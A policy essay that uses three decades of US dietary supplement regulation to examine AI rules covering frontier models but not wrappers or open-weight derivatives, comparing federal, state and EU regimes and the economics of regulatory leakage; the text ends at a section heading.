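# What dietary supplement regulation suggests about AI rules that cover some products and not their close substitutes

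## How does US law separate supplements from drugs, and what is the parallel in AI?

Dietary supplements are vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products that people swallow to add to what they eat. US law treats them as a kind of food, so a company can sell most of them without permission. Before selling a new prescription drug, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees both, that the drug is safe and that it works. The same shop often sells both a few shelves apart, and people buy them for overlapping reasons.

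AI rules have begun to divide a market in a similar way. They apply mainly to the companies that build the most capable models, and they place few or no requirements on many apps built on those models or on modified copies of downloadable models. The current legal divide between supplements and drugs dates from 1994, so there are three decades of experience with it.

### What each maker must do

The legal distinction between supplements and drugs starts with intended use, which is the purpose a seller gives the product, judged from the seller's claims and conduct. The U.S. Code's definition of "drug" includes articles intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, and articles other than food intended to affect the structure or working of the body. The same capsule can therefore be a supplement if the seller offers it to support healthy joints and follows the rules for such claims,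 but a drug if the seller offers it as a treatment for arthritis.

After an adulterated drug killed more than 100 people, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to prove drugs safe before marketing them, according to the review *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives in Herbal and Dietary Supplement Associated Hepatotoxicity*. Amendments in 1962 added proof of effectiveness. But the FDA has no authority to require that supplements be approved for safety or effectiveness before sale, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explained in *Dietary Supplements* (2013).

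| | New prescription drug | Dietary supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker runs clinical trials and needs FDA approval of safety and effectiveness | The maker judges safety itself; for some new ingredients it must send the FDA its evidence 75 days ahead |
| At sale | The label carries the uses the FDA has approved; drug manufacturing rules apply | The label lists the ingredients and identifies the product as a supplement; the maker must hold evidence for its claims; manufacturing rules follow those for food |
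| After sale | The maker reports adverse events; the FDA can withdraw its approval | The firm named on the label reports serious adverse events within 15 business days; the FDA can inspect, warn, sue, order a recall or ban an ingredient |
| Who must prove what | The maker proves safety and benefit before the first sale | The government proves danger, or some other violation, before removal |

The bottom row matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody knows whether a product is safe, it can't be sold as a drug, but in most cases it can be sold as a supplement.

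Supplements are still regulated, though people often say they aren't. The Natural Products Association (NPA), a trade association, reports in *FDA oversight of dietary supplements* that the FDA inspects hundreds of plants a year, receives notice of certain label claims and reviews evidence on new ingredients. GAO counted 120 inspections of supplement firms in 2008 and 410 in the first nine months of 2012. Congress has also required firms since December 2007 to report serious adverse events, such as death, a life-threatening experience, hospital admission or a birth defect. Firms must also keep records of milder complaints for six years. A food safety law later gave the FDA power to order recalls of adulterated food, including supplements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014) notes. The NPA calls this oversight "comprehensive", but "lightly regulated"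 is a fairer description because nearly all of the oversight happens once people are already taking the product.

### The main parts of the 1994 law

The U.S. Congress set the present boundary between supplements and drugs in the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (DSHEA). To count as a supplement, a product must contain at least one "dietary ingredient". These include vitamins, minerals, amino acids, herbs and other plant products, any "dietary substance" that people take to increase their total intake, and extracts or combinations of any of these. The maker must intend people to swallow the product, must label it as a dietary supplement and must not present it as ordinary food or a whole meal. The definition does not require the ingredient to have any benefit.

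"Dietary substance" is the vaguest entry on the list. Cara Welch, the head of the FDA's supplement office, said in October 2026 that the agency was reexamining how it interprets the term (Masterson, 2026, *FDA reexamining dietary substance definition as industry seeks clarity on novel ingredients*). Its interpretation could decide whether some novel ingredients have any lawful route to market.

Whether a drug can also be sold as a supplement generally depends on which use came first. Once a company has won approval for a substance as a drug, or has begun substantial, publicly known clinical trials of it, others generally cannot start selling it as a supplement. But if somebody sold it as a food or supplement earlier, it can generally stay on sale, even after it is approved as a drug.

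DSHEA also took dietary ingredients out of the legal category of food additives, which may have been its most important change. A food additive needs FDA approval unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. According to *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*, the FDA tended to treat supplement ingredients as additives before 1994, and too often viewed the supplements containing them as adulterated, which meant they could not lawfully be sold. After the exclusion, the FDA could no longer use the additive rules to demand evidence before supplements were sold.

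The only advance review left for supplements is a notice to the FDA about certain new ingredients. Ingredients sold in the United States before October 15, 1994 don't need one. Later ingredients count as new, and unless one has already been in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form, the maker or distributor must tell the FDA why it expects the ingredient to be safe at least 75 days before selling it. The FDA does not issue an approval, and a company that has heard nothing after 75 days can start selling. A product sold without a required notice is automatically considered adulterated. FDA's *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements* notes that companies must evaluate safety whether or not they have to file a notice.

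Companies had no final guidance on what a notice should contain until October 2026, 32 years after the Act, when the FDA issued guidance on identity and safety. GAO had pointed out the gap in 2000 and again in 2009, and the FDA had circulated a draft in 2011. Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*, reported that the FDA takes a flexible, case-by-case approach to safety evidence in the final guidance, accepts alternative testing methods, and suggests 25 years of documented use as a benchmark for ingredients that rely on their history of use. Industry welcomed the flexibility but doubted that some of the recommendations were practical. Further guidance is still to come on the unresolved sections.

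Compliance with the notice rule looks poor, although nobody can measure it well. Steven Tave, then director of the FDA's supplement office, calculated that companies had filed less than 25 percent of the notices they owed. His figure is an informed guess, because the agency seemed to have no accurate way of counting the missing notices, according to Natural Products Insider, which reported it. HBW Insight's *FDA's Puzzle* reports that after 25 years the FDA had received about 1,200 notices from a market of 80,000 or more products, but that comparison overstates the problem because many products share ingredients and many ingredients are exempt.

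A company can also lawfully avoid the notice by deciding for itself that a new compound is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), putting it in a conventional food, and later using it in supplements as something already in the food supply. Companies have not had to tell the FDA about GRAS decisions, but in August 2026 the agency proposed requiring them to do so (Masterson, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). This would at least let officials see which substances companies have cleared on their own judgement.

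DSHEA allowed the FDA to write rules for how companies make, pack and store supplements, but required the agency to model them on food rules and barred any standard that lacks a generally available test method. The FDA phased in the rules by company size, reaching the last group of firms in 2010. A manufacturing inspection can establish that a capsule was made cleanly and to specification, but not that its contents work.

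To remove a supplement from the market as adulterated, the government must prove every element of its case, and the court decides the issue afresh instead of deferring to the agency. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 342* treats a supplement as adulterated if it poses "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests, or in the ordinary way if the label gives no directions. The government has less to prove for new ingredients, where a lack of adequate safety information is enough. The health secretary can also declare an imminent hazard, but cannot delegate that decision and must then promptly open a formal proceeding to confirm or withdraw the declaration.

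This gives companies that sell the older ingredients a reason not to study them closely. A company that finds a problem with its product has done part of the government's work and produced evidence that anyone can use against it.

### How the law came about, and the case for and against it

DSHEA ended a dispute between the FDA and the supplement industry that had lasted most of the twentieth century. Hutt (2009), in *The history & future of the Dietary Supplement Health & Education Act*, gives the fullest account, though a partisan one, because Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel in the early 1970s, later helped draft DSHEA for an industry association. The FDA's first targets, in the 1920s, were cod liver oil products that contained less vitamin than their labels stated. By the 1950s the agency was bringing hundreds of court actions. When these failed to slow the industry, it proposed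 regulations limiting which nutrients supplements could contain and in what amounts. Hearings on the proposal in 1968 and 1969 included 162 witnesses. In 1976 Congress passed the Proxmire amendment, which, according to the FDA's later summary, barred the agency from limiting the potency of vitamins and minerals in supplements or classifying them as drugs solely because of their potency.

The last round began with a 1990 food labelling law that required the FDA to write rules on health claims for most foods. Supplements were legally foods, so the agency was going to regulate them in the same way, as *Dietary Supplements* (Porter, 1993) explained. By Hutt's account, FDA commissioner David Kessler then announced that the agency would approve no disease-prevention claims for supplements and would pursue most ingredients other than essential vitamins and minerals as illegal additives. Health food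 stores across the country campaigned against the plan, and angry customers confronted candidates in the 1994 elections. Even sceptics in Congress gave ground. Senator Edward Kennedy told colleagues that several provisions of the supplement bill concerned him, but that he wanted a compromise and accepted that people who used supplements deserved to have them available (Congressional Record, 1994). The bill passed without objection a few weeks before the elections.

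There was a real case for regulating supplements less strictly than drugs. Congress found that almost half of the country's 260 million people regularly took supplements, that good nutrition could prevent some chronic disease and hold down medical spending, and that the existing rules were an "ad hoc, patchwork" policy. President Bill Clinton said in *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* that the law would bring "common sense" to the subject. Drug-style trials are also expensive, and few firms could earn the money back on something like vitamin C, which every competitor can sell. Requiring such trials would probably have removed many harmless products along with the bad ones. And people had been taking many of these ingredients for generations, which is some evidence that they do not cause obvious harm at ordinary doses.

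Long use can reveal that a product makes many people ill within hours, but it is much worse at revealing injuries that are rare, slow to develop, or caused only by combining a supplement with a prescription drug. DSHEA also exempted ingredients according to when they were first sold, so it treated a herb with centuries of use the same as a compound that reached shops in early 1994. After leaving office, Kessler objected that the law covers many substances with no nutritional value and lets companies sell them without showing that they are safe or effective.

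In the Act's findings, Congress declared that safety problems with supplements were "relatively rare", 13 years before it required any supplement firm to report a serious injury. The statement may have been true, but firms had no duty to report the complaints they received, so a small number of known injuries was weak evidence for it.

Hutt defends DSHEA by arguing that the law was adequate and the FDA failed to use it. He claims that Kessler ordered staff not to enforce the law, in the hope that Congress would repeal it, and that the agency did almost no enforcement for a decade. Kessler left the FDA in 1997, so his orders can hardly explain all ten years. Hutt's other explanation, a shortage of money, is more convincing, but it is also a problem for his defence. A system that relies on finding bad products after they go on sale needs a well-funded agency, and DSHEA did not guarantee one.

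### A market that outgrew its overseer

The number of supplement products rose quickly. Congress put the number at about 4,000 in 1994, from some 600 manufacturers. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Dietary Supplements* (2005) cited an FDA estimate of more than 29,000, and FDA officials gave GAO a figure of 55,000 for 2009. The review *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* puts the current total above 125,000, so 100,000 is a cautious round figure for today.

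These are all rough estimates, as the sales figures show. The estimate for 1994 is at least $4 billion a year. The NPA expects US sales of over $70 billion in 2025, while the oncology review gives $150 billion for 2024, so the two figures almost certainly cover different things. One reason the estimates are rough is that the FDA has not had a full list of what it oversees. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency lacked information on who the supplement firms were, where they were and what their products contained.

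Online selling and an ageing population must have contributed to this growth alongside DSHEA. In 1994 Congress believed that almost half of Americans took supplements, and for 2009 to 2010 GAO cited a survey finding that almost half of adults did. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but the share of people taking supplements seems to have changed little while the number of products grew nearly fourteenfold. The growth was mostly in variety, which makes product-by-product oversight hard. Even the 410 inspections in 2012 were few for a market of 55,000 products.

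### The parallel in AI

On the AI side, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the strongest model that OpenAI or Anthropic currently sells. A wrapper is an app that sends its users' requests to another company's model and adds its own instructions, interface and branding. For example, a homework app might forward a pupil's question to a frontier model with a hidden instruction to reply like a patient tutor. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) others can download, run and alter, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024. An open-weight derivative is a model made by altering an open-weight model, usually by training it further. Nous Research made Hermes 3 from Llama 3.1 in this way.

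Frontier models correspond roughly to drugs, and wrappers and derivatives to supplements. Someone with a sore knee can choose between an approved painkiller and glucosamine. Similarly, a person who feels low can choose between a large developer's own chatbot and a companion app from a firm they have never heard of, and may not know that different rules apply.

The parallel is loose, especially for wrappers. A wrapper often runs on a model that the model's developer has already tested, so some of that testing carries over to the app, whereas a lawful supplement does not normally contain a tested drug. Derivatives look more like supplements, because further training can remove the safeguards that the original developer tested. Rules for frontier models are also much less strict than rules for drugs, and mostly do not require approval before sale.

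The hypothesis is that regulating some products heavily and their close substitutes lightly itself causes harm. Sellers and buyers would shift towards the lightly regulated products, buyers would misjudge which products had been checked, and officials would learn of failures late. The supplement record supports this only if those things happened and the legal line drawn in 1994 helps explain them, beyond the effects of rising demand and an understaffed regulator. Applying the result to AI also requires that people use wrappers and derivatives in place of frontier developers' own products, and that checks on the original model do not already protect those users.

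## Which AI products do frontier rules cover, and which do they leave out?

A capsule's legal category depends mostly on what the seller claims. Coverage under frontier rules, the laws and government programmes aimed at the developers of frontier models, depends mostly on how much computing power was used to train a model, how much money its developer makes, what the model can do and sometimes whether its weights are public. A company can't escape these rules by rewording an advert, but it can stay outside them by building on a model that somebody else trained.

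As of December 2026, the main rules for frontier AI are a federal review programme, a California law, a New York law that starts in January, and the European Union's AI Act. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and most cover a narrower set of dangers than drug approval does. Drug reviewers check whether a drug harms the person who takes it, while the federal programme covers hacking and the two state laws cover catastrophes. Nobody working under those three would check whether a frontier developer's own chatbot gives a depressed teenager bad advice.

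### The federal review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Wiley, 2026) traces the order to the arrival of models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The final order allows the government up to 30 days with each new model, down from 90 in an earlier plan.

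*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether each model is covered. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

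A developer can therefore decline to participate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by a major developer as one possible gap in coverage, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. But Wiley expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damaging its reputation and drawing the attention of national security officials. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which gives developers who know of it a good reason to cooperate.

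The order does not mention open-weight models. Their exemption comes from the framework that the agencies wrote afterwards, which the White House showed to selected companies on August 4 and has not published. Outsiders know about it from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It leaves out open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Once a model's weights are public, the framework therefore gives officials no basis for objecting to what other people do with them, including making derivatives.

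Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by US companies, while Axios mentions no nationality. The difference probably has little practical effect, because Chinese developers were never likely to submit models to a voluntary American scheme before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that the open-weight models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, appear to escape review.

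Less capable closed models seem to be outside the framework too. Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would be left out, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the likely candidates for review. The regulated class is very small, perhaps a few models at any time.

A supplement maker can read the statute to find out what would turn its product into a drug, but an AI developer who wasn't included in the August briefing can't read the framework, and nobody without a security clearance can read the test. Some makers of open-weight models told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some also feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", so the exemption could also hurt the companies that have it.

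### Has the exemption for open models changed since August?

The exemption appears not to have changed, though it is hard to be sure because the framework is unpublished. Officials described the exemption as provisional when they presented it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, and Xinhua's sources said that an exempt model could face review later if its capabilities jumped.

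No such extension has been reported since. On September 9, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and the right asking the White House to publish the document. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A day later, CBS News confirmed that the document was still unreleased. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, wrote that the public still did not know, among other things, which models it covered. The administration could have changed the exemption privately and told only the companies concerned.

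A second federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The name reflects a separate order of the same day, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor to assess them independently, and a board committee to oversee all of this (The News International, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*).

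Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that it is not legally binding. It applies to companies rather than types of model, so unlike the review, it covers Nvidia, a leading American maker of open-weight models. But it covers only the six companies that signed it, so it doesn't apply to someone who downloads an Nvidia model and alters it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and does not exempt open-weight models. It covers developers that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. But the developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself, so someone who uses little computing power to alter another developer's very large model does not become a frontier developer.

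All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not retaliate against staff who warn of catastrophic danger. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and large developers have further duties:

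- They must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.
- Their transparency reports must summarise those assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. No official has to agree that a model is safe, and a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has largely complied. The law works by exposing developers' safety practices to outsiders, who may not object.

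"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a thousand people were each harmed after separate conversations with a chatbot, the total would not count, because they were not harmed in a single incident. Harm from supplements is also usually spread across separate incidents.

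New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. But it gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

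A computing threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms from having to prove that their models are harmless, but it is a rough measure of danger. Meta says that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, under half of the California threshold, yet the model was among the most capable with public weights when it came out in 2024. As developers get more from each operation, models below the threshold will be able to do what only models above it could do before. California partly addresses this by requiring its technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

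### Does federal law override the states?

The administration has been trying for a year to override state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. Federal law overrides state law only when Congress has legislated or has given an agency the power to make binding rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the main attempts, but no statute.

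The December 2025 order, number 14365, directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The group has the stronger argument, at least about the statement itself, because a policy statement is only the agency's view and a court can reject it.

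The pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 act covered far more than frontier developers, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. Before a court ruled on either suit, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law based on giving people notice. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

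Congress may settle the matter in 2027. A bipartisan House draft in June would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for people who deploy or use AI.

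This would put the rules most at risk where frontier developers are most heavily regulated. SB 53 and RAISE consist largely of transparency and reporting duties for developers, though the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. State laws on companion apps would mostly be safe. In November, however, Trahan published a summary calling for the federal rules to be a floor, which would preserve stricter state laws and override weaker ones. If the final bill takes that form, California and New York could keep any provision that is more protective than the federal one, though someone would first have to decide what counts as "more protective".

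### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers many more models. Under European Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the California threshold, and it can generate language, images or video. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

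The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1's largest version is over this threshold, so the same model can be subject to the Act's heaviest duties in Europe and fall outside SB 53 in California. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the European market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The US supplement law also made an exception for ingredients already on sale, but that exception has no end date.

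Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their providers can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the guidelines, explains that a downloadable model qualifies only if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it, although the licence may include reasonable safety restrictions. Under the guidelines, the licence also can't limit use based on the number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 probably doesn't qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

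The Act does not settle what happens when somebody modifies a model, so the Commission uses a test based on computing power. A person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other. A modifier who meets the test takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties.

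Very few modifications use anywhere near a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. When a company continues training the same model in the same way, computing power grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion more. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each uses 100 million tokens, one fifty-thousandth of that 5 trillion. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take far less. The test can identify a company that has more or less built a new model, but it is nearly useless for identifying one that has made an existing model more dangerous.

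According to Orrick's analysis, neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a model whose modification falls below the threshold. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, but people who modify a model have no duty to tell the provider what they changed. The provider of a closed model can use a contract to require reports and keep a right to audit. The provider of an open-source model is much less able to do this, because burdensome terms could make it lose the open-source exemption. The altered model's documentation may therefore be out of date. Orrick adds that the guidelines do not settle whether several small modifications by the same company are counted together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

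### Other laws that reach wrappers

A wrapper's maker does not train a model, and adding hidden instructions and branding uses no training compute, so the wrapper does not meet any of these thresholds. Several other kinds of law still apply to the app because of what it does or what its maker promises.

Consumer protection law covers the widest range of AI products. The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. They apply to a two-person app company as much as to OpenAI. An app maker that advertises a "clinically proven" chatbot without evidence breaks the same law as a supplement seller who does the same. But these laws do not require anyone to test an app before launch, and enforcement depends on officials or injured customers noticing a problem.

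Some states have separate rules for companion apps. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state, even if it runs on another company's model. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for users of any age. The operator of a small companion app may have more specific legal duties in this area than the frontier developer whose model it uses.

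Medical device law, like drug law, applies according to a product's intended use. A chatbot offered to diagnose or treat depression can be a medical device and may need FDA clearance. Much the same chatbot offered to help people relax can be a general wellness product, a low-risk product for healthy living that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Sellers can therefore change a chatbot's legal category by changing how they describe its purpose, as supplement sellers have done with their products since 1994.

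In Europe, the AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the models inside them. Since August 2026, providers of systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Heavier duties, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale, apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These duties depend on how the system is used, so a wrapper company and a frontier developer face the same requirements if they sell the same hiring tool. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring.

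### Four products compared

Suppose a large laboratory has trained a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells its own chat app. A small firm runs a companion app that sends its users' messages to that model. Another company fine-tunes an open-weight model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, keeps the altered weights private and sells the result as an assistant under its own brand. An anonymous person trains the refusals out of another open-weight model and uploads the copy to a hosting site, where anyone can download it for free. All four have users in California, New York and the EU.

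| | Laboratory's own chat app | Companion app calling that model | Company's fine-tuned open-weight model | Anonymous altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review (voluntary) | Yes, if the NSA director decides the model is covered | No, though the laboratory may have submitted the model | Almost certainly not | No |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Yes, including the duties of large developers | No | No | No |
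| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, including those for systemic risk | No | Not under the one-third test, but possibly because of the branding | No |
| Consumer protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for a free upload, and nobody to pursue |
| State companion-chatbot laws | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship with a user | Yes | Only if it acts as a companion | No |
| Medical device law | Only if offered for a medical purpose | Only if offered for a medical purpose | Only if offered for a medical purpose | Only if offered for a medical purpose |
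| EU duty to disclose that users are talking to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until somebody builds a chatbot with it |
| EU high-risk duties | Only for listed uses, such as hiring | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | Fall on whoever puts it to a listed use |

The companion app's users benefit from any tests the laboratory ran on its model, such as tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons. But the firm has added a personality, perhaps a memory, and instructions to keep the conversation going, and no frontier rule requires anyone to test that combination. The rules therefore cover apps built on another company's model indirectly, but the harms they leave out are mainly the ones that companion apps seem most likely to cause.

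The fine-tuned assistant is the hardest to classify. Its maker keeps the weights private, so it is arguably a closed model, and the federal exemption for open models might not apply. This hardly matters while the assistant is well short of the state of the art. But a company could one day fine-tune an open-weight model into something much better at hacking than the original, and the reported definition does not make clear whether the exemption would cover it. In Europe, Orrick notes, EU product guidance cited by the Commission suggests that a company that sells a modified model under its own name or trademark may be responsible for it even if the computing power used to modify it falls below the one-third threshold.

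The anonymous copy comes closest to being left out altogether. The developer of the original model may have had duties before it released the weights, but those duties don't require it to track down altered versions. None of the four sets of frontier rules requires the hosting site to test what people upload. A firm that builds a companion app on the copy takes on the same duties as the maker of any other companion app. That firm may be the first business in the chain with a legal duty to the people using the altered model, and it may not know what the uploader changed.

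## Why do products and buyers move to the less regulated side?

A rule that covers one product but exempts a close substitute can push business towards the substitute, because the rule adds cost or delay. A drug company, for example, pays for clinical trials and then waits for a decision. A seller can keep its product roughly the same but change the label, claims or design so that lighter rules apply, which lawyers and economists call regulatory arbitrage. Buyers can also switch to the substitute if it is cheaper or easier to get.

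Any of these steps can fail. If complying is cheap, sellers have little reason to avoid the rule, and if the substitute is poor, buyers stay with the regulated product. People also choose unregulated products for reasons unrelated to the rule, so a large unregulated market doesn't prove that the rule created it.

### Evidence from shopping bags and power stations

Plastic bag bans provide some of the clearest measurements of this shift. Taylor's *Bag leakage* compares places in California that banned thin carryout bags with places that did not, to estimate how the bans affected sales of other bags. The bans removed 40 million pounds of carryout bags a year, but shoppers bought 12 million pounds more trash bags. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120 percent. Shoppers had been reusing between 12 and 22 percent of the free carryout bags as bin liners, and after the bans they paid for replacements.

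The switching therefore offset about 30 percent of the reduction. Total plastic use still fell, according to the Chicago Booth business school's account of the research. Some American retailers also got round bag bans by giving away thicker plastic bags that the bans did not cover.

Economists call this kind of shift "leakage". Fowlie, in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a limit on greenhouse gases from California's electricity supply that exempted out-of-state power producers. In the simulation, the partial rule achieved about a third of the reductions of a complete one, at more than twice the cost per ton. Taylor, by contrast, used data on actual sales.

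Fowlie also found that partial regulation can work better than complete regulation. If the exempt producers are cleaner than the regulated ones, pollution falls when business moves to them. And where a few large firms already hold back output to keep prices high, regulating all of them can cost buyers more than the extra cut in pollution is worth. Whether an exemption is a mistake depends on how harmful the exempt product is and how many people move to it.

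### How much switching would cancel a rule's benefit?

A simple model puts those two things together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Total harm = (regulated users × their harm rate) + (unregulated users × their harm rate)

Suppose 80,000 people use a regulated product that harms 5 in every thousand users, and 20,000 use an unregulated substitute that harms 10 in every thousand. Together, the products harm 400 + 200 = 600 people. A new rule then cuts the regulated product's rate from 5 to 3 in every thousand. If nobody switches, the total falls by 160, to 240 + 200 = 440.

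Switching raises a person's harm rate from 3 to 10 per thousand, so every thousand switchers add 7 harms. The gain vanishes once about 22,900 people, or 29 percent of the regulated group, have switched. In general, the share that cancels the gain is the fall in the regulated rate divided by the gap between the unregulated rate and the new regulated rate, here 2 ÷ 7. That share depends heavily on the substitute's harm rate but not on the number of users.

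| Harms per thousand users of the unregulated product | Share of regulated users who must switch to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 4% |

If the substitute is no more dangerous than the regulated product was before the rule, switching can't raise total harm above its earlier level. If the substitute is ten times as dangerous, total harm can rise even if only a small share of buyers switch.

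The model leaves out benefits, so it doesn't show whether people who give up both products are better or worse off. It also treats every user as average, which is a more serious weakness because the effect of some rules depends more on which users leave than on how many. Suppose that 800 people, one percent of the regulated group, accounted for all 160 of the harms that the rule prevents. If those 800 switched to a product that let them carry on as before, the whole gain would disappear.

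### Red yeast rice and lovastatin

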